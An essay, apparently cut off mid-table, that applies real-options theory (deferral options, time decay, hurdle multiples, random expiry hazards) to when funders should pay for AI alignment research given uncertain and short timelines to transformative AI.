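# The option to delay funding alignment research, and how short AI timelines make it expire

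## The choice between starting, staging and waiting

AI alignment research is work meant to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Some researchers examine the internal computations of models, some design training methods, and others look for ways to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors do. An *alignment direction* is one such line of work, treated as a unit that a funder either pays for or doesn't. Nobody can confidently predict which directions will matter for future AI systems.

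A funder that is unsure about a research direction can pay for all of it now, pay for a small first part and decide on the rest after seeing the result, or keep its money and decide when it knows more. Economists call the second option *staging*. They have analysed such choices since the 1970s, chiefly for factories, oil fields and land, and have shown that waiting can be worth a good deal even when a project already looks profitable. But waiting is worth something only while there is still time to act, and in alignment research that time may run out.

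### What a funder commits

Recent grant programmes give an idea of the sums involved. According to *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project fund on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a document for applicants, set grants at £50,000 to £1 million and recommended that projects last 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 months where AISI itself paid. The fund's website, AISI's *The Alignment Project*, reports that the first round awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects, or roughly £450,000 each. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, expected to spend about $40 million in five months under its 2025 call for proposals. Its *A Call for AI Safety Research* invited requests for anything from credits to run experiments on commercial AI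 models to seed money for new research organisations. A funder could use the credits for a cheap first stage, while founding an organisation is much closer to a full start.

Such grants mainly buy researchers' time and computing, which a funder cannot resell. Economists call this spending a sunk cost. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, traces sunk costs to assets that suit only one use. A steel plant can only make steel, so if demand for steel falls, the plant loses value for every possible buyer and selling it recovers little. He also counts new employees as a partly irreversible investment, because hiring, training and firing them all cost money. Two years spent on a failed method are lost in much the same way, although the researchers usually keep their general skills and other projects may reuse their code. But the team could have spent those years on another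 direction, and where experienced researchers are scarce, that loss may exceed the money spent.

How safely a funder can postpone an alignment direction depends on how many years are left. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) illustrates the asymmetry between starting and postponing with a canal through Everglades National Park. Building the canal would damage the park permanently, but a government that waits can still build it next year.

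The philosopher Toby Ord made a case for waiting in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He imagined someone who spends a decade on ways to make self-improving AI safer. She may learn afterwards that a different part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord called this difficulty nearsightedness, and he thought it quite plausible that specific research done immediately had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. However, he assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away, so a funder who expects much less time cannot simply adopt his estimate.

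### Why waiting can beat a profitable start

Pindyck shows the principle with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the factory is worth $1,100, so a firm that builds today makes an expected profit of $300. By the usual textbook rule, it should go ahead. If the firm instead waits a year and builds only if the price has gone up, its expected profit in today's money is $386. The firm gives up the first year's sale, but it no longer risks paying $800 for a factory worth $550. Pindyck takes the $86 difference between the two plans as the value of being able to decide later.

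Even in this example, the firm should build at once if the factory cost less than $642, because the sale lost by waiting would then outweigh the protection against a bad price.

The extra value depends on irreversibility, uncertainty and the freedom to postpone all being present:

- If the firm could always get its money back, McDonald and Siegel point out, waiting would have no value, since the firm could build now and undo the decision later.
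- If there is nothing to find out, delay gains nothing either. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis for environmental decisions, makes the point about ignorance that no further information can resolve.
- And if the firm must build today or never, Pindyck's factory is a good investment and the firm should build it.

Irreversibility alone is therefore not a reason to wait. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, two founders of this literature, made this point in 1974. Fisher and Hanemann quote the passage in reply to a critic in *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), and add that immediate development can be the right choice even when more information is coming.

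A *deferral option* is the freedom to postpone an irreversible commitment and decide later with more information. The name comes from finance, where a call option gives its holder the right, but not the duty, to buy a share at a fixed price. A funder with money and a research direction it could support holds a similar option. Funding the direction uses up the option, and Pindyck argues that the costs of the investment should include the value of the lost option. Staging avoids part of this loss. *Real Options*, a primer on the subject, describes staged investment as a series of outlays in which the investor can abandon the project midway, so each stage is an option on the later stages.

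### Why the option ends

Many financial options have an *expiry*, the date after which the holder can no longer use the option. An option tends to lose value as that date approaches, which traders call time decay. Outside finance, Pindyck gives the example of a patent or mineral lease that is about to run out. He concludes that the less time there is to delay, the less irreversibility should affect the decision.

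For alignment research, the equivalent event is the arrival of *transformative AI*, meaning AI that could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* plots six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history to show how large a change he had in mind. On those measures, the change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death and both world wars. Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) uses a threshold that is easier to apply. The AI must be capable of taking over the world if misaligned, and it must be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

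The option lapses at that point because a finding about training or supervision helps only if developers use it while they build and train a system. If they have already released a system that has the wrong aims and is powerful enough to escape human control, there may be nobody able to apply a better training method that appears a year later. If the system turns out well, the late finding adds little because the danger it addressed has passed. Ord reaches a similar conclusion about plans in general. He expects serious disruption to plans that come to fruition after the threshold, and thinks that for many purposes people should want theirs to produce results before it.

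Giving the option a single expiry date is a simplification. Ord compares the approach of very capable AI to hikers walking up into a cloud, who cannot say at which step they entered it. Muehlhauser adds that events may largely settle the outcome before anyone sees its full effects, so the option could expire before the transformation was visible. Some alignment work might also stay useful for a while after the date, such as work on systems that developers had not yet built. The cut-off is still a reasonable first approximation because it captures how this case differs from the widget factory, where the firm loses one sale for each year of delay but can wait as long as it likes.

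Climate policy is a closer parallel. A government that delays controlling emissions until the science improves avoids spending money it cannot recover, but according to the OECD chapter, warming continues in the meantime and is also irreversible. An alignment funder also risks an irreversible loss either way, since it may waste a grant if it funds now or get the research too late if it waits.

The funder has to stop waiting well before the option expires, because research takes time. *Lead time* is the time from first funding a direction to getting results that can affect how developers build AI systems. The *last useful start date* is the deadline minus the lead time. If transformative AI arrived at the end of 2030 and a direction needed three years, a funder would have to start funding it by the end of 2027.

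The Alignment Project shows how long funded research can take to produce results. It opened at the end of July 2025. One applicant, citing a funding decision around 19 November and a start within two weeks, complained that this left no time to recruit researchers. On that timetable, a project of 6 to 24 months would finish between June 2026 and December 2027, or 10 to 28 months after the launch, and developers would still have to take up its results. Later funding rounds also don't always come when expected. In February 2026, Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reported that a second round of grants would follow later in the year, but AISI now says on the fund's website that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

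### An example with numbers

Suppose a research direction costs 10 units. Success is worth 30 units to the funder and failure is worth nothing. The funder gives the direction a 0.4 chance of success.

Starting now costs 10 for certain and brings in 30 with probability 0.4:

0.4 × 30 − 10 = 2

Now suppose that a year's wait would reveal which case holds. The funder then pays only if the news is good:

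0.4 × (30 − 10) = 8

Starting is worthwhile, but waiting is worth four times as much. Waiting gains the funder an expected 6 by avoiding a 0.6 chance of spending 10 on a failure.

So far the year has cost nothing. Let *q* be the chance that work begun a year later still finishes in time, and assume that work begun now certainly does. After good news the funder now pays 10 for a chance *q* of getting 30, so waiting is worth

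0.4 × (30*q* − 10) = 12*q* − 4

This equals 2, the value of starting at once, when *q* is 0.5.

| Chance *q* that the later start finishes in time | Value of waiting | Value of starting now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | Wait |
| 0.75 | 5 | 2 | Wait |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | Either |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 | Start |
| one third or less | 0 | 2 | Start |

In the last row the value falls only to zero because a funder who has waited that long would not pay even after good news, since the chance of finishing would be too small to justify spending the 10.

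The break-even point may look surprisingly low. A delay that carries a one-in-four risk of missing the deadline is still worth accepting here, because the information saves so much. But the result depends heavily on the prize. Write *C* for the cost, *V* for the value of a success and *p* for its probability. Waiting is better when

(1 − *p*) × *C* > *p* × *V* × (1 − *q*)

The left side is the money that waiting saves, and the right side is the success it forfeits. With a prize of 100 instead of 30, the funder should start at once whenever *q* is below 0.85. A funder who believes that a working alignment method would be worth many times its cost should therefore accept only a small risk of being late. The choice also depends on the assumed chance that work begun today would finish in time. If that chance were below five in six, starting now would lose money on average with the original prize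 of 30.

The example depends on two further assumptions. One is that information arrives without anyone doing the work. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning, and contrast it with dependent learning, where the decision-maker can learn what it needs to know only by acting. A funder might learn independently if other laboratories published results that settled the question, or if new AI models behaved in ways that ruled a method out. If only work on the direction can reveal its worth, the funder learns nothing by waiting a year. It then faces the same gamble with less time left, worth 12*q* − 10, which can never exceed the 2 it could have had by starting. Staging avoids this problem because the funder gets the information by paying for part of the work.

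The other assumption is that the deadline is known. With a fixed date, *q* is below 1 only because nobody can tell exactly how long the research will take. In practice the date is uncertain too, and a funder has to judge both at once. Waiting can help a funder choose a research direction, but it may not help them predict the date. Ord considers it very unlikely that the uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive will be resolved before it is almost here, and he argues that by then only the crudest responses will be possible.

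## Time decay in finance and what it does not imply

A deferral option loses value as its expiry approaches, but that loss alone does not give a funder a reason to hurry. In financial economists' exact theory of how options lose value, the loss never justifies exercising an option early by itself. Early exercise makes sense only if waiting has a separate disadvantage, and the size of that disadvantage determines how good a project must look before starting it is better than waiting.

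### What a call option is worth

Traders call the fixed price in a call option its strike price. *The Pricing of Options and Corporate Liabilities* (Black and Scholes, 1973) distinguishes American options, which the holder can exercise on any day up to expiry, from European options, which the holder can exercise only on the last day. A funder's option to delay is American.

If the strike price is 100 and the share trades at 120, the holder can gain 20 by exercising today. The option normally sells for more than 20, and traders call the excess its time value. Time value exists because the holder's possible losses are limited but the possible gains are not. The option pays 50 if the share climbs to 150, but if the share drops to 50, the holder doesn't buy it and loses only the price of the option.

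Black and Scholes priced options by combining them with shares so that their movements cancel. In their illustration, a share costs $15, an option on it costs $5, and the option moves by 50 cents for each dollar the share moves. An investor who buys one share and sells two options is protected against small moves. If the investor keeps adjusting the mix, the portfolio carries no risk and must earn the ordinary interest rate, and only one option price makes that true. The result assumes a constant interest rate, constant volatility, no dividends and no trading costs.

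With zero interest and a share price *S* equal to the strike, their formula shrinks to

Option price = *S* × [2*N*(*σ*√*T* / 2) − 1]

Here *T* is the number of years left and *σ* is the volatility, the standard deviation of the share's yearly return. *N* is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the number in brackets. For a share price of 100 and a volatility of 40 percent, the formula gives the prices below. The last column shows theta, the rate of time decay at that moment, as a loss per year.

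| Time left | Option price | Theta (loss per year) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 31.1 | 3.7 |
| 3 years | 27.1 | 4.3 |
| 1 year | 15.9 | 7.8 |
| 3 months | 8.0 | 15.9 |
| 1 month | 4.6 | 27.6 |

The option's price is roughly proportional to the square root of the time left, so cutting that time to a quarter roughly halves the price. This is because a share's ups and downs partly cancel over a long period. The share typically ends up about twice as far from its starting price after four years as after one, and the option's average payoff grows with that distance. For short periods and moderate volatility, the price is close to 0.4 × *Sσ*√*T*, which here is 16 times the square root of the years left. If the share price stays at 100, the option's price falls by 4.0 in the first of the four years and by 15.9 in the last, with half of that last year's fall coming in the final three months.

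The acceleration depends on the share staying near the strike price. At a share price of 200, the same option has a time value of 11.5 with four years left, 0.9 with one year left and practically nothing with three months left. By then the holder is almost sure to buy, so the freedom not to buy is worth little. The option to delay funding similarly has little value when a research direction looks worth far more than it costs, because more time to reconsider would rarely change the decision.

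### Why decay is no reason to exercise early

Theta measures what the holder loses if the share price doesn't change, but share prices rarely stay still. In Black and Scholes's example, a $5 move in either direction costs the investor who sold the two options 75 cents, because the buyer gains more from a rise than they lose from an equal fall. The option's steady loss of value compensates the seller for this, and is what the buyer pays to profit from large moves.

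If the interest rate is zero and investors expect the share neither to rise nor to fall, the two effects balance on average. The four-year option in the table costs 31.1 today. After a year it will be worth 27.1 if the share is still at 100, but its average value over all the prices the share might reach remains 31.1.

Exercising early also doesn't preserve the time value. If a share trades at 120, an option on it with a strike price of 100, a volatility of 40 percent and a year left is worth 29.2, while exercising it brings in 20. If the share price doesn't change, the option will be worth 28.5 in a month. A holder who exercises today to avoid that 0.7 loss gives up 9.2 immediately.

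Robert Merton proved the general result in 1973. As Black and Scholes report it, a call on a share that pays no dividends is always worth more than its holder could get by exercising it, so a rational holder keeps it until expiry. To see why, suppose two investors each have 100 in cash and a call that lets them buy the share for 100. The first exercises now and keeps the share until the expiry date, while the second keeps her cash in the bank until then. If the share ends above 100, she buys it and has the same share as the first investor, plus the interest. If it ends below 100, she keeps her cash, which is worth more than his share. She can't end up worse off, however volatile the share is and however little time is left. Even an investor who is convinced that the share will fall does better by selling the option than by exercising it.

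By the same argument, time decay alone does not justify funding alignment research early. If a research direction begun on the last possible day were as useful as one begun today, a funder should wait until that day, however fast its option was losing value.

The argument fails if the share pays dividends, because the first investor collects them while the second waits. *American Options*, a textbook chapter by Kwok, explains that a holder who exercises early gains the dividends but loses the interest on the strike price and the protection against a fall in the share price. When the share price is high enough, a fall below the strike is so unlikely that the protection is worth less than the dividends, and the holder should exercise.

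### What waiting costs in research

A firm that delays building a factory gives up the income the factory would already be earning. McDonald and Siegel call this income forgone rents, and it is the counterpart of the dividend. Delaying alignment research can also mean forgone rents, because developers could use an early finding in the systems they build next year, and other researchers could build on it.

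Under short AI timelines, the chance of finishing before the deadline probably matters more. Suppose a funder thinks a research direction has an 80 percent chance of producing results in time if it starts today, and a 72 percent chance if it starts in a year. If results in time are worth 50 units, waiting a year lowers the direction's expected value from 40 to 36, a loss of a tenth. The loss is similar to the dividends an option holder misses on a share that pays out 10 percent a year.

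This loss is separate from time decay, which lowers the value of the option rather than the value of the research it would fund. A funder with thirty years and a three-year project also has an expiring option, but a one-year delay barely changes the project's chance of finishing in time. With five years left, the same delay could reduce that chance substantially. Short timelines therefore strengthen the case for starting early by increasing the loss from waiting, and they also leave less time to learn anything useful.

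The value lost by waiting probably varies from year to year. It may be negligible at first, then rise steeply near the last date when starting research would still be useful. That date, rather than the arrival of transformative AI, corresponds to a call option's expiration date.

### How far value must exceed cost

Once waiting forfeits some of a research direction's value, a funder can ask how valuable the direction must be to justify starting it. McDonald and Siegel derived this threshold for an option that never expires. Let *C* be the cost of the direction and *V* its expected value if the funder starts today, with the chance of failure already included. *V* fluctuates at random with volatility *σ*. The interest rate is *r*, and waiting forfeits a fraction *δ* of *V* each year, as the holder of a stock option misses the stock's dividends. On average, *V* grows at the rate *r* − *δ*.

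The funder's rule is to start as soon as *V* reaches some threshold *H*. It then gains *H* − *C*, but the gain lies in the future and may never come, so the funder has to discount it. Because *V* moves by percentages, the discount for a rise from 50 to 100 is the same as for a rise from 100 to 200. A fourfold rise is two doublings in a row, so its discount factor is the square of the factor for one doubling. A power of *V*/*H* has this property, which gives the waiting strategy a value today of

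(*H* − *C*) × (*V*/*H*)^*b*

The exponent *b* is the positive solution of

½*σ*²*b*(*b* − 1) + (*r* − *δ*)*b* − *r* = 0

The first two terms add up to the average growth rate of *V^b*. The equation sets that rate equal to the interest rate, so growth and discounting offset each other while the funder waits.

It remains to choose the best threshold. Raising *H* increases the eventual gain but makes it later and less likely. Setting the derivative of the strategy's value with respect to *H* to zero gives *H* = *b*(*H* − *C*), and therefore

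*H* = *C* × *b*/(*b* − 1)

The fraction *b*/(*b* − 1) is the *hurdle multiple*, the ratio of expected value to cost at which starting becomes better than waiting.

With interest and payout rates of 4 percent and a volatility of 20 percent, the equation for *b* reduces to *b*(*b* − 1) = 2, so *b* is 2 and the hurdle multiple is also 2. The funder should start only when the direction is worth twice its cost. Dixit and Pindyck obtain the same threshold in their 1994 textbook. *Getting real with Real Options* (Grasselli, 2018) compares it with the threshold of 1 implied by the simple rule of investing whenever value exceeds cost. A volatility of 20 percent is not extreme, since McDonald and Siegel give the same figure for the stock market.

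Trying a few thresholds confirms the result. Suppose the direction costs 100 and is now worth exactly 100, so starting immediately gains nothing.

| Threshold for starting | Gain on starting | Discount factor | Value of the plan today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 20 | 0.69 | 13.9 |
| 150 | 50 | 0.44 | 22.2 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.25 | 25.0 |
| 300 | 200 | 0.11 | 22.2 |

In this example *V* has only an even chance of ever reaching 200, and the expected delay reduces the discount factor further, to a quarter. Waiting until *V* reaches 200 is still the best plan, and it makes the option worth a quarter of the project's cost, even though investing immediately would earn no profit.

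The multiple depends heavily on the cost of waiting. If the interest rate and the volatility stay the same, it changes as follows.

| Yearly cost of waiting, as a share of value | *b* | Hurdle multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.19 | 6.4 |
| 2% | 1.41 | 3.4 |
| 4% | 2.00 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 4.45 | 1.29 |
| 20% | 9.22 | 1.12 |

As the cost of waiting approaches zero, *b* approaches 1 and the multiple grows without limit. This agrees with Merton's result that the holder of a call on a stock that pays no dividends should never exercise it if the call never expires.

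Uncertainty, by contrast, raises the multiple. With interest and the cost of waiting both at 4 percent, doubling the volatility to 40 percent raises it from 2 to 3.7. McDonald and Siegel's calculations go as far as a volatility of 100 percent a year. At that volatility, with 2 percent interest and no expected change in the project's value, the multiple is 26.9. It falls to 8.4 if the investor expects the value to shrink by 5 percent a year, and to 2.9 at 25 percent a year. A funder with very uncertain estimates therefore can't conclude that it should start merely because a research direction looks worth ten times its cost. If delay reduces the value fast enough, though, a much smaller multiple is sufficient.

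### When the option has a fixed expiry

The multiple of 2 assumes that the funder can wait forever. When there is a fixed last date, McDonald and Siegel work backwards from it. On that date the investor can no longer wait and should invest if the project is worth more than it costs, so the hurdle multiple is 1. Before then, the option to wait still has some value, so the multiple is higher.

*American Options* shows that just before the last day, an investor who delays briefly loses the project's payout but earns interest on the unspent cost. When the payout rate equals the interest rate and the project is worth more than it costs, the lost payout exceeds the interest. With so little time left, protection against a fall in the project's value is worth almost nothing, so the investor should start. The multiple therefore falls smoothly to 1 as the last day approaches.

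If the payout rate is below the interest rate, the multiple approaches the ratio of the interest rate to the payout rate instead. At 4 percent interest and a 2 percent payout, the investor should still demand twice the cost just before expiry, and the threshold drops to the cost only at expiry. This exception probably matters little under short timelines, because a year of delay is likely to lose far more value than the grant would earn in interest.

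The multiple at intermediate dates has no simple formula, but a restricted case, in which a funder can start only today or on one final date, gives a rough idea of the numbers. As before, interest and payout rates are 4 percent and volatility is 20 percent.

| Time until the final date | Hurdle multiple today |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.28 |
| 3 months | 1.19 |
| 1 month | 1.13 |
| None | 1.00 |

If a direction costs 100 and is worth 140, a funder with unlimited time should wait, but this funder should start today even with a year left. If the funder could act on any day up to the final date, the first three figures would be higher, but they would still fall to 1 as that date approached.

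Grasselli calculated the full version numerically and found that the threshold can rise slowly towards its no-expiry level as the option's life lengthens. He considers the no-expiry answer a poor approximation for options lasting only a couple of years. A funder who expects transformative AI within a few years should therefore not use the rule of thumb that a project must be worth twice its cost. McDonald and Siegel, whose formula has no fixed expiry date, expected this omission to matter less for projects whose value declines quickly. The multiples in the previous section's table support them, since a 20 percent cost of waiting lowers the multiple to 1.12 even without an expiry date.

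*Technical Uncertainty in Real Options with Learning* (Al-Aradi, Cartea and Jaimungal, 2018) shows the same pattern in a model of oil exploration, a setting closer to research. An investor doesn't know how much oil a field holds but gets better estimates over time. When the option is far from expiry, an investor with a low estimate demands a high oil price before committing, partly because the estimate may still change. Near expiry, the investor has little time left to learn, so this reason weakens and the decision depends on whether the oil is likely to cover the costs of extracting it.

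### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The main parts of a call option have counterparts in the choice to fund a research direction.

| | Call option on a share | Option to fund an alignment direction |
|---|---|---|
| What the holder pays | Strike price | Cost of the research |
| What the holder gets | The share | The expected value of the results |
| Cost of waiting | Dividends missed | Lower chance of finishing in time, later use of findings |
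| Last day | Expiry date in the contract | Last useful start date, which nobody knows for certain |
| Source of new information | The share price | Other laboratories' results, the behaviour of new AI models |

With both a financial option and the option to fund alignment research, the payment is irreversible, the holder can decline to make it, and the last chance to make it eventually passes. The general argument about waiting therefore applies to both. The precise numbers transfer less well, largely because nobody trades research directions on a market.

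Black and Scholes's pricing method requires a share that investors can buy and sell continuously. Grasselli points out that research and development is almost by definition about products that nobody sells yet, so their risks match those of traded assets imperfectly at best. He modelled an investor who can hedge only part of the risk. The threshold for investing was lowest when the project had no correlation with any traded asset, but it still exceeded the cost, so waiting can be valuable even without a market in which to hedge.

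Grasselli also found that a more risk-averse investor invests earlier, and that an extremely risk-averse one invests as soon as the project's value reaches its cost. This finding is harder to apply to alignment because the investor in his model receives a project of known value on paying, which ends the uncertainty. A funder who pays for research still doesn't know whether it will succeed. Making a grant is more like taking on a risk than ending one, so a cautious funder has no similar reason to hurry.

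McDonald and Siegel's remarks on public projects fit an alignment funder better. A government that has built a canal can't sell the public benefits the way a firm could sell a factory at its market value, so *V* is only its analysts' best guess, adjusted for risk. An alignment funder also has a best guess, but no price history for estimating how much that guess will fluctuate. Since the hurdle multiple is sensitive to volatility, a figure such as 2 illustrates the reasoning but shouldn't serve as a funding rule.

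Volatility also comes from a different source in research. A share price moves every day without any effort from the option's holder, whereas a funder's estimate of a neglected research direction may hardly move until someone works on it. McDonald and Siegel's multiple falls to 1 when volatility is zero and the expected value isn't growing. Waiting to fund an obscure method may therefore bring little benefit, even if its payoff is very uncertain, because the value of waiting depends on how much the funder will learn before it has to decide.

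The holder of a call also has a contract, so nobody else can use up the option. McDonald and Siegel compare this to a firm with a patent, and contrast it with an unprotected innovator, whose product may become worthless if a rival introduces a better one first. Like the unprotected innovator, an alignment funder has no exclusive right, but a rival's success is usually good for the funder, because the world gets the safety benefit and the funder keeps its money.

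The funder should therefore count only the difference that its own grant makes. Suppose that a research direction has an expected value of 30 units and costs 10, and that another funder has a one-in-three chance of paying for equivalent work in time. The first funder's grant then adds only 20 units, and the ratio of value to cost falls from 3 to 2. With a hurdle multiple of 2.5, the funder would now wait instead of starting.

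If several funders reason this way, each may wait for another to pay, and the last useful start date may pass with the work unfunded. The holder of a stock option doesn't face this problem, because they don't receive a share when another investor exercises an option. To avoid it, alignment funders would have to tell each other what they intend to support, so that each could judge whether the work would happen without its money.

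Finally, a call option expires worthless if the share price is below the strike price. But a research project cut off by the deadline may leave partial results that other people or AI systems can use, so the loss from starting late could be smaller than the comparison with a share option implies.

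## Uncertain arrival dates and research that takes years

The hurdle multiple of 2 applies to a funder who can wait forever, and the multiple that falls to 1 applies to a funder who knows the last day they can act. Alignment funders are in neither position, because they think transformative AI could arrive next year, in five years or much later, and can at best attach a probability to each. The *arrival hazard* expresses these probabilities as a yearly rate of arrival, given that transformative AI has not arrived yet. At a constant hazard of 20 percent, the average wait is five years (1 divided by 0.2), and the chance of arrival in the next twelve months is 18 percent.

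### How the hazard enters the hurdle

Suppose first that research produces results immediately. A research direction funded before the arrival then keeps its full value. The arrival harms only a funder who is still waiting, because the option to fund becomes worthless.

Let *λ* be the hazard and *F* the value of the unused option. Over a short time *dt*, there are two possibilities:

- With probability *λ dt*, transformative AI arrives and the funder loses *F*.
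- Otherwise the funder still has the option, and its value has changed along with *V*, the expected value of the direction.

The risk of arrival therefore costs the funder *λF* a year on average. Waiting also has to earn the ordinary interest, *rF* a year. To make up for both, a surviving option must grow at an average rate of *r* + *λ*, where previously *r* was enough. The waiting strategy's value is still proportional to *V^b*, so the equation for *b* becomes

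½*σ*²*b*(*b* − 1) + (*r* − *δ*)*b* − (*r* + *λ*) = 0

The hazard appears next to the interest rate in the last term. It does not appear next to *δ*, the yearly share of value lost by waiting, in the middle term, because that term describes how *V* grows while the option survives. If transformative AI still hasn't arrived by next year, a research direction started then is worth as much as before. The best threshold is again *C* × *b*/(*b* − 1).

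If the interest and payout rates are both 4 percent and volatility is 20 percent, the equation reduces to *b*(*b* − 1) = 2 + 50*λ*.

| Arrival hazard per year | Average time to arrival | *b* | Hurdle multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No arrival | 2 | 2.00 |
| 8% | 12.5 years | 3 | 1.50 |
| 20% | 5 years | 4 | 1.33 |
| 36% | 2.8 years | 5 | 1.25 |

Short timelines lower the hurdle, with a hazard of 16 percent a year reducing the multiple from 2 to 1.37. Adding that 16 percent to *δ* by mistake would exaggerate the effect, reducing the multiple to 1.12. The difference arises because a funder that waits keeps its money if transformative AI arrives first. If a research direction costs 100 and is worth 150, and its value shrinks by 16 percent a year, a year's delay loses 24. If there is instead a 16 percent chance that transformative AI arrives during the year, the funder risks missing a net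 gain of 50, so the average loss is 8.

Carr (1998), in *Randomization and the American Put*, used a random expiry date to approximate the price of an option to sell a share at a fixed price on any day up to a known date. There is no exact explicit formula for that price. In his first approximation, the option expires with a constant hazard, which makes the problem equivalent to one with no expiry and an adjusted discount rate. He credits this result to earlier work on portfolios. When Carr's option expires, the holder still receives whatever exercising it would bring, whereas an alignment funder receives nothing, so the funder loses more from the hazard.

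An option with a constant hazard of expiring has no time decay. Carr points out that it gets no closer to expiry as time passes, so the price at which the holder should exercise it never changes. Similarly, a funder who assumes a constant hazard of 20 percent a year and sees five years pass without transformative AI still expects it in another five years, and still needs a direction to be worth 1.33 times its cost. This threshold is lower than that of a funder with unlimited time, but it doesn't fall as the years pass.

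Carr assumes that investors can spread the risk of early expiry over many options on different shares. This assumption is harder to apply to alignment research, because transformative AI would end every alignment option at once. The multiples in the table therefore suit a funder who cares only about average results.

### Adding the lead time

Research takes time, and this considerably changes the effect of short timelines. Suppose a research direction has a lead time of exactly three years, and the funder knows that transformative AI will arrive in five. The funder can wait up to two years without affecting the chance of finishing in time, but work started later will finish too late. If the arrival date is instead uncertain, with a constant hazard of *λ* per year, work with a lead time of *L* years that starts before AI arrives has probability *e*^(−*λL*) of finishing in time. This probability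 is the same whenever the work starts, so there is no last useful start date.

| Start of three-year work | Chance of finishing if arrival is known to be in 5 years | Chance, as seen today, at a constant 20% hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 100% | 55% |
| In 1 year | 100% | 45% |
| In 2 years | 100% | 37% |
| In 3 years | 0 | 30% |
| In 5 years | 0 | 20% |

Both columns assume the same average arrival date. In the last column, each year of delay removes 18 percent of the remaining chance, because transformative AI might arrive during that year. If it doesn't, the funder again has a 55 percent chance.

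To include the lead time in the hurdle, let *V* now be the expected value of the results if they come in time. It still allows for the chance that the research fails, but no longer for the chance that it is late. Starting today is then worth *V* × *e*^(−*λL*) before costs. The funder should start when this reaches *b*/(*b* − 1) times the cost, so the hurdle multiple for *V* is

*b*/(*b* − 1) × *e*^(*λL*)

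A higher hazard lowers the first factor, because the option to wait is worth less, and raises the second, because the work is more likely to come too late. At a hazard of 20 percent, the multiple is 1.33 × 1.22 = 1.63 for one-year work and 1.33 × 1.82 = 2.43 for three-year work.

| Arrival hazard | No lead time | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years | Lead time at which the multiple is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
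| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | Any |
| 8% | 1.50 | 1.62 | 1.76 | 1.91 | 2.24 | 3.6 years |
| 20% | 1.33 | 1.63 | 1.99 | 2.43 | 3.62 | 2.0 years |
| 36% | 1.25 | 1.79 | 2.57 | 3.68 | 7.56 | 1.3 years |

The last column gives the break-even lead time. With no deadline, the funder should wait until the research is worth twice its cost, the threshold from McDonald and Siegel. The hazard lowers that threshold for research that takes less than the break-even time and raises it for research that takes longer.

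Short timelines can therefore reverse a funder's choice between two research directions. Suppose each costs 100. One takes a year and would be worth 180 if finished in time, while the other takes three years and would be worth 220. With no deadline, the funder should start the slow direction and wait on the fast one, since only the slow one is worth more than twice its cost. At a 20 percent hazard, the funder should start the fast one, because 180 exceeds its hurdle of 163, and wait on the slow one, because 220 falls short of its hurdle of 243.

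Most of the slow direction's hurdle comes from the risk of finishing too late, not from the value of waiting. Three-year work has only a 55 percent chance of being in time, so it must be worth 1.82 times its cost to break even. Below that, the funder shouldn't pay for it even if the choice is now or never. Between 1.82 and 2.43 times the cost, starting now would be profitable on average, but waiting for a better estimate is more valuable.

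A funder might also look for ways to finish sooner. At a 20 percent hazard, cutting the lead time by a year improves a direction's prospects as much as increasing the value of its results by 22 percent. A team that already has the necessary equipment may therefore be worth hiring even if it costs more.

Uncertainty about the lead time can be an advantage. At this hazard, work that always takes three years has a 55 percent chance of finishing in time, but work that is equally likely to take one year or five has a 59 percent chance. This is because finishing two years early raises the chance more than finishing two years late lowers it. If the deadline were known to be four years away, though, the three-year work would certainly finish in time, and the work of uncertain length would have only an even chance.

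### When the hazard rises

A constant hazard simplifies calculation, but many plausible views imply a rising one. Suppose a funder is certain that transformative AI will arrive within ten years and considers each year equally likely. The hazard is then one in ten in the first year, one in nine in the second because only nine years remain, and one in two by the ninth.

Ano (2026), in *Multiple Stopping Options on a Geometric Random Walk*, includes this even spread among his examples of random expiry. His option gives the right to sell a share whose price goes up or down by a fixed factor each period. The option expires on a date the holder doesn't know in advance, so it resembles a funder's option more closely than Carr's does. Ano proves that the holder should exercise at least as readily as if the option were certain to last until the latest possible date. If the hazard never falls, the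 holder should also become more willing to exercise as time passes.

Ano's option pays as soon as the holder exercises it. When research takes years, a rising hazard also matters because work that starts later faces a higher hazard before it is finished. As the start is delayed, the chance of finishing in time falls at a yearly rate equal to the hazard at the planned completion date minus the hazard today. This loss reduces the value of the research itself, so it adds to *δ*, like a dividend. Under a constant hazard the difference is zero, which is why *δ* stayed the same in the earlier formula. With a known deadline, the difference is zero until the last useful start date and infinite from then on.

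Suppose the hazard is 5 percent now and rises by 5 percentage points every year, which gives an even chance that transformative AI arrives within about 4.4 years. For three-year work, the hazard at completion is always 15 points higher than at the start, so the yearly loss from waiting increases from 4 to 19 percent. For one-year work, it increases to 9 percent. The table shows the situation at later dates if transformative AI hasn't arrived by then and the other parameters are unchanged.

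| Years from now | Hazard at that time | Chance that one-year work finishes | Its hurdle multiple, at most | Chance that three-year work finishes | Its hurdle multiple, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 93% | 1.39 | 69% | 1.64 |
| 1 | 10% | 88% | 1.42 | 59% | 1.90 |
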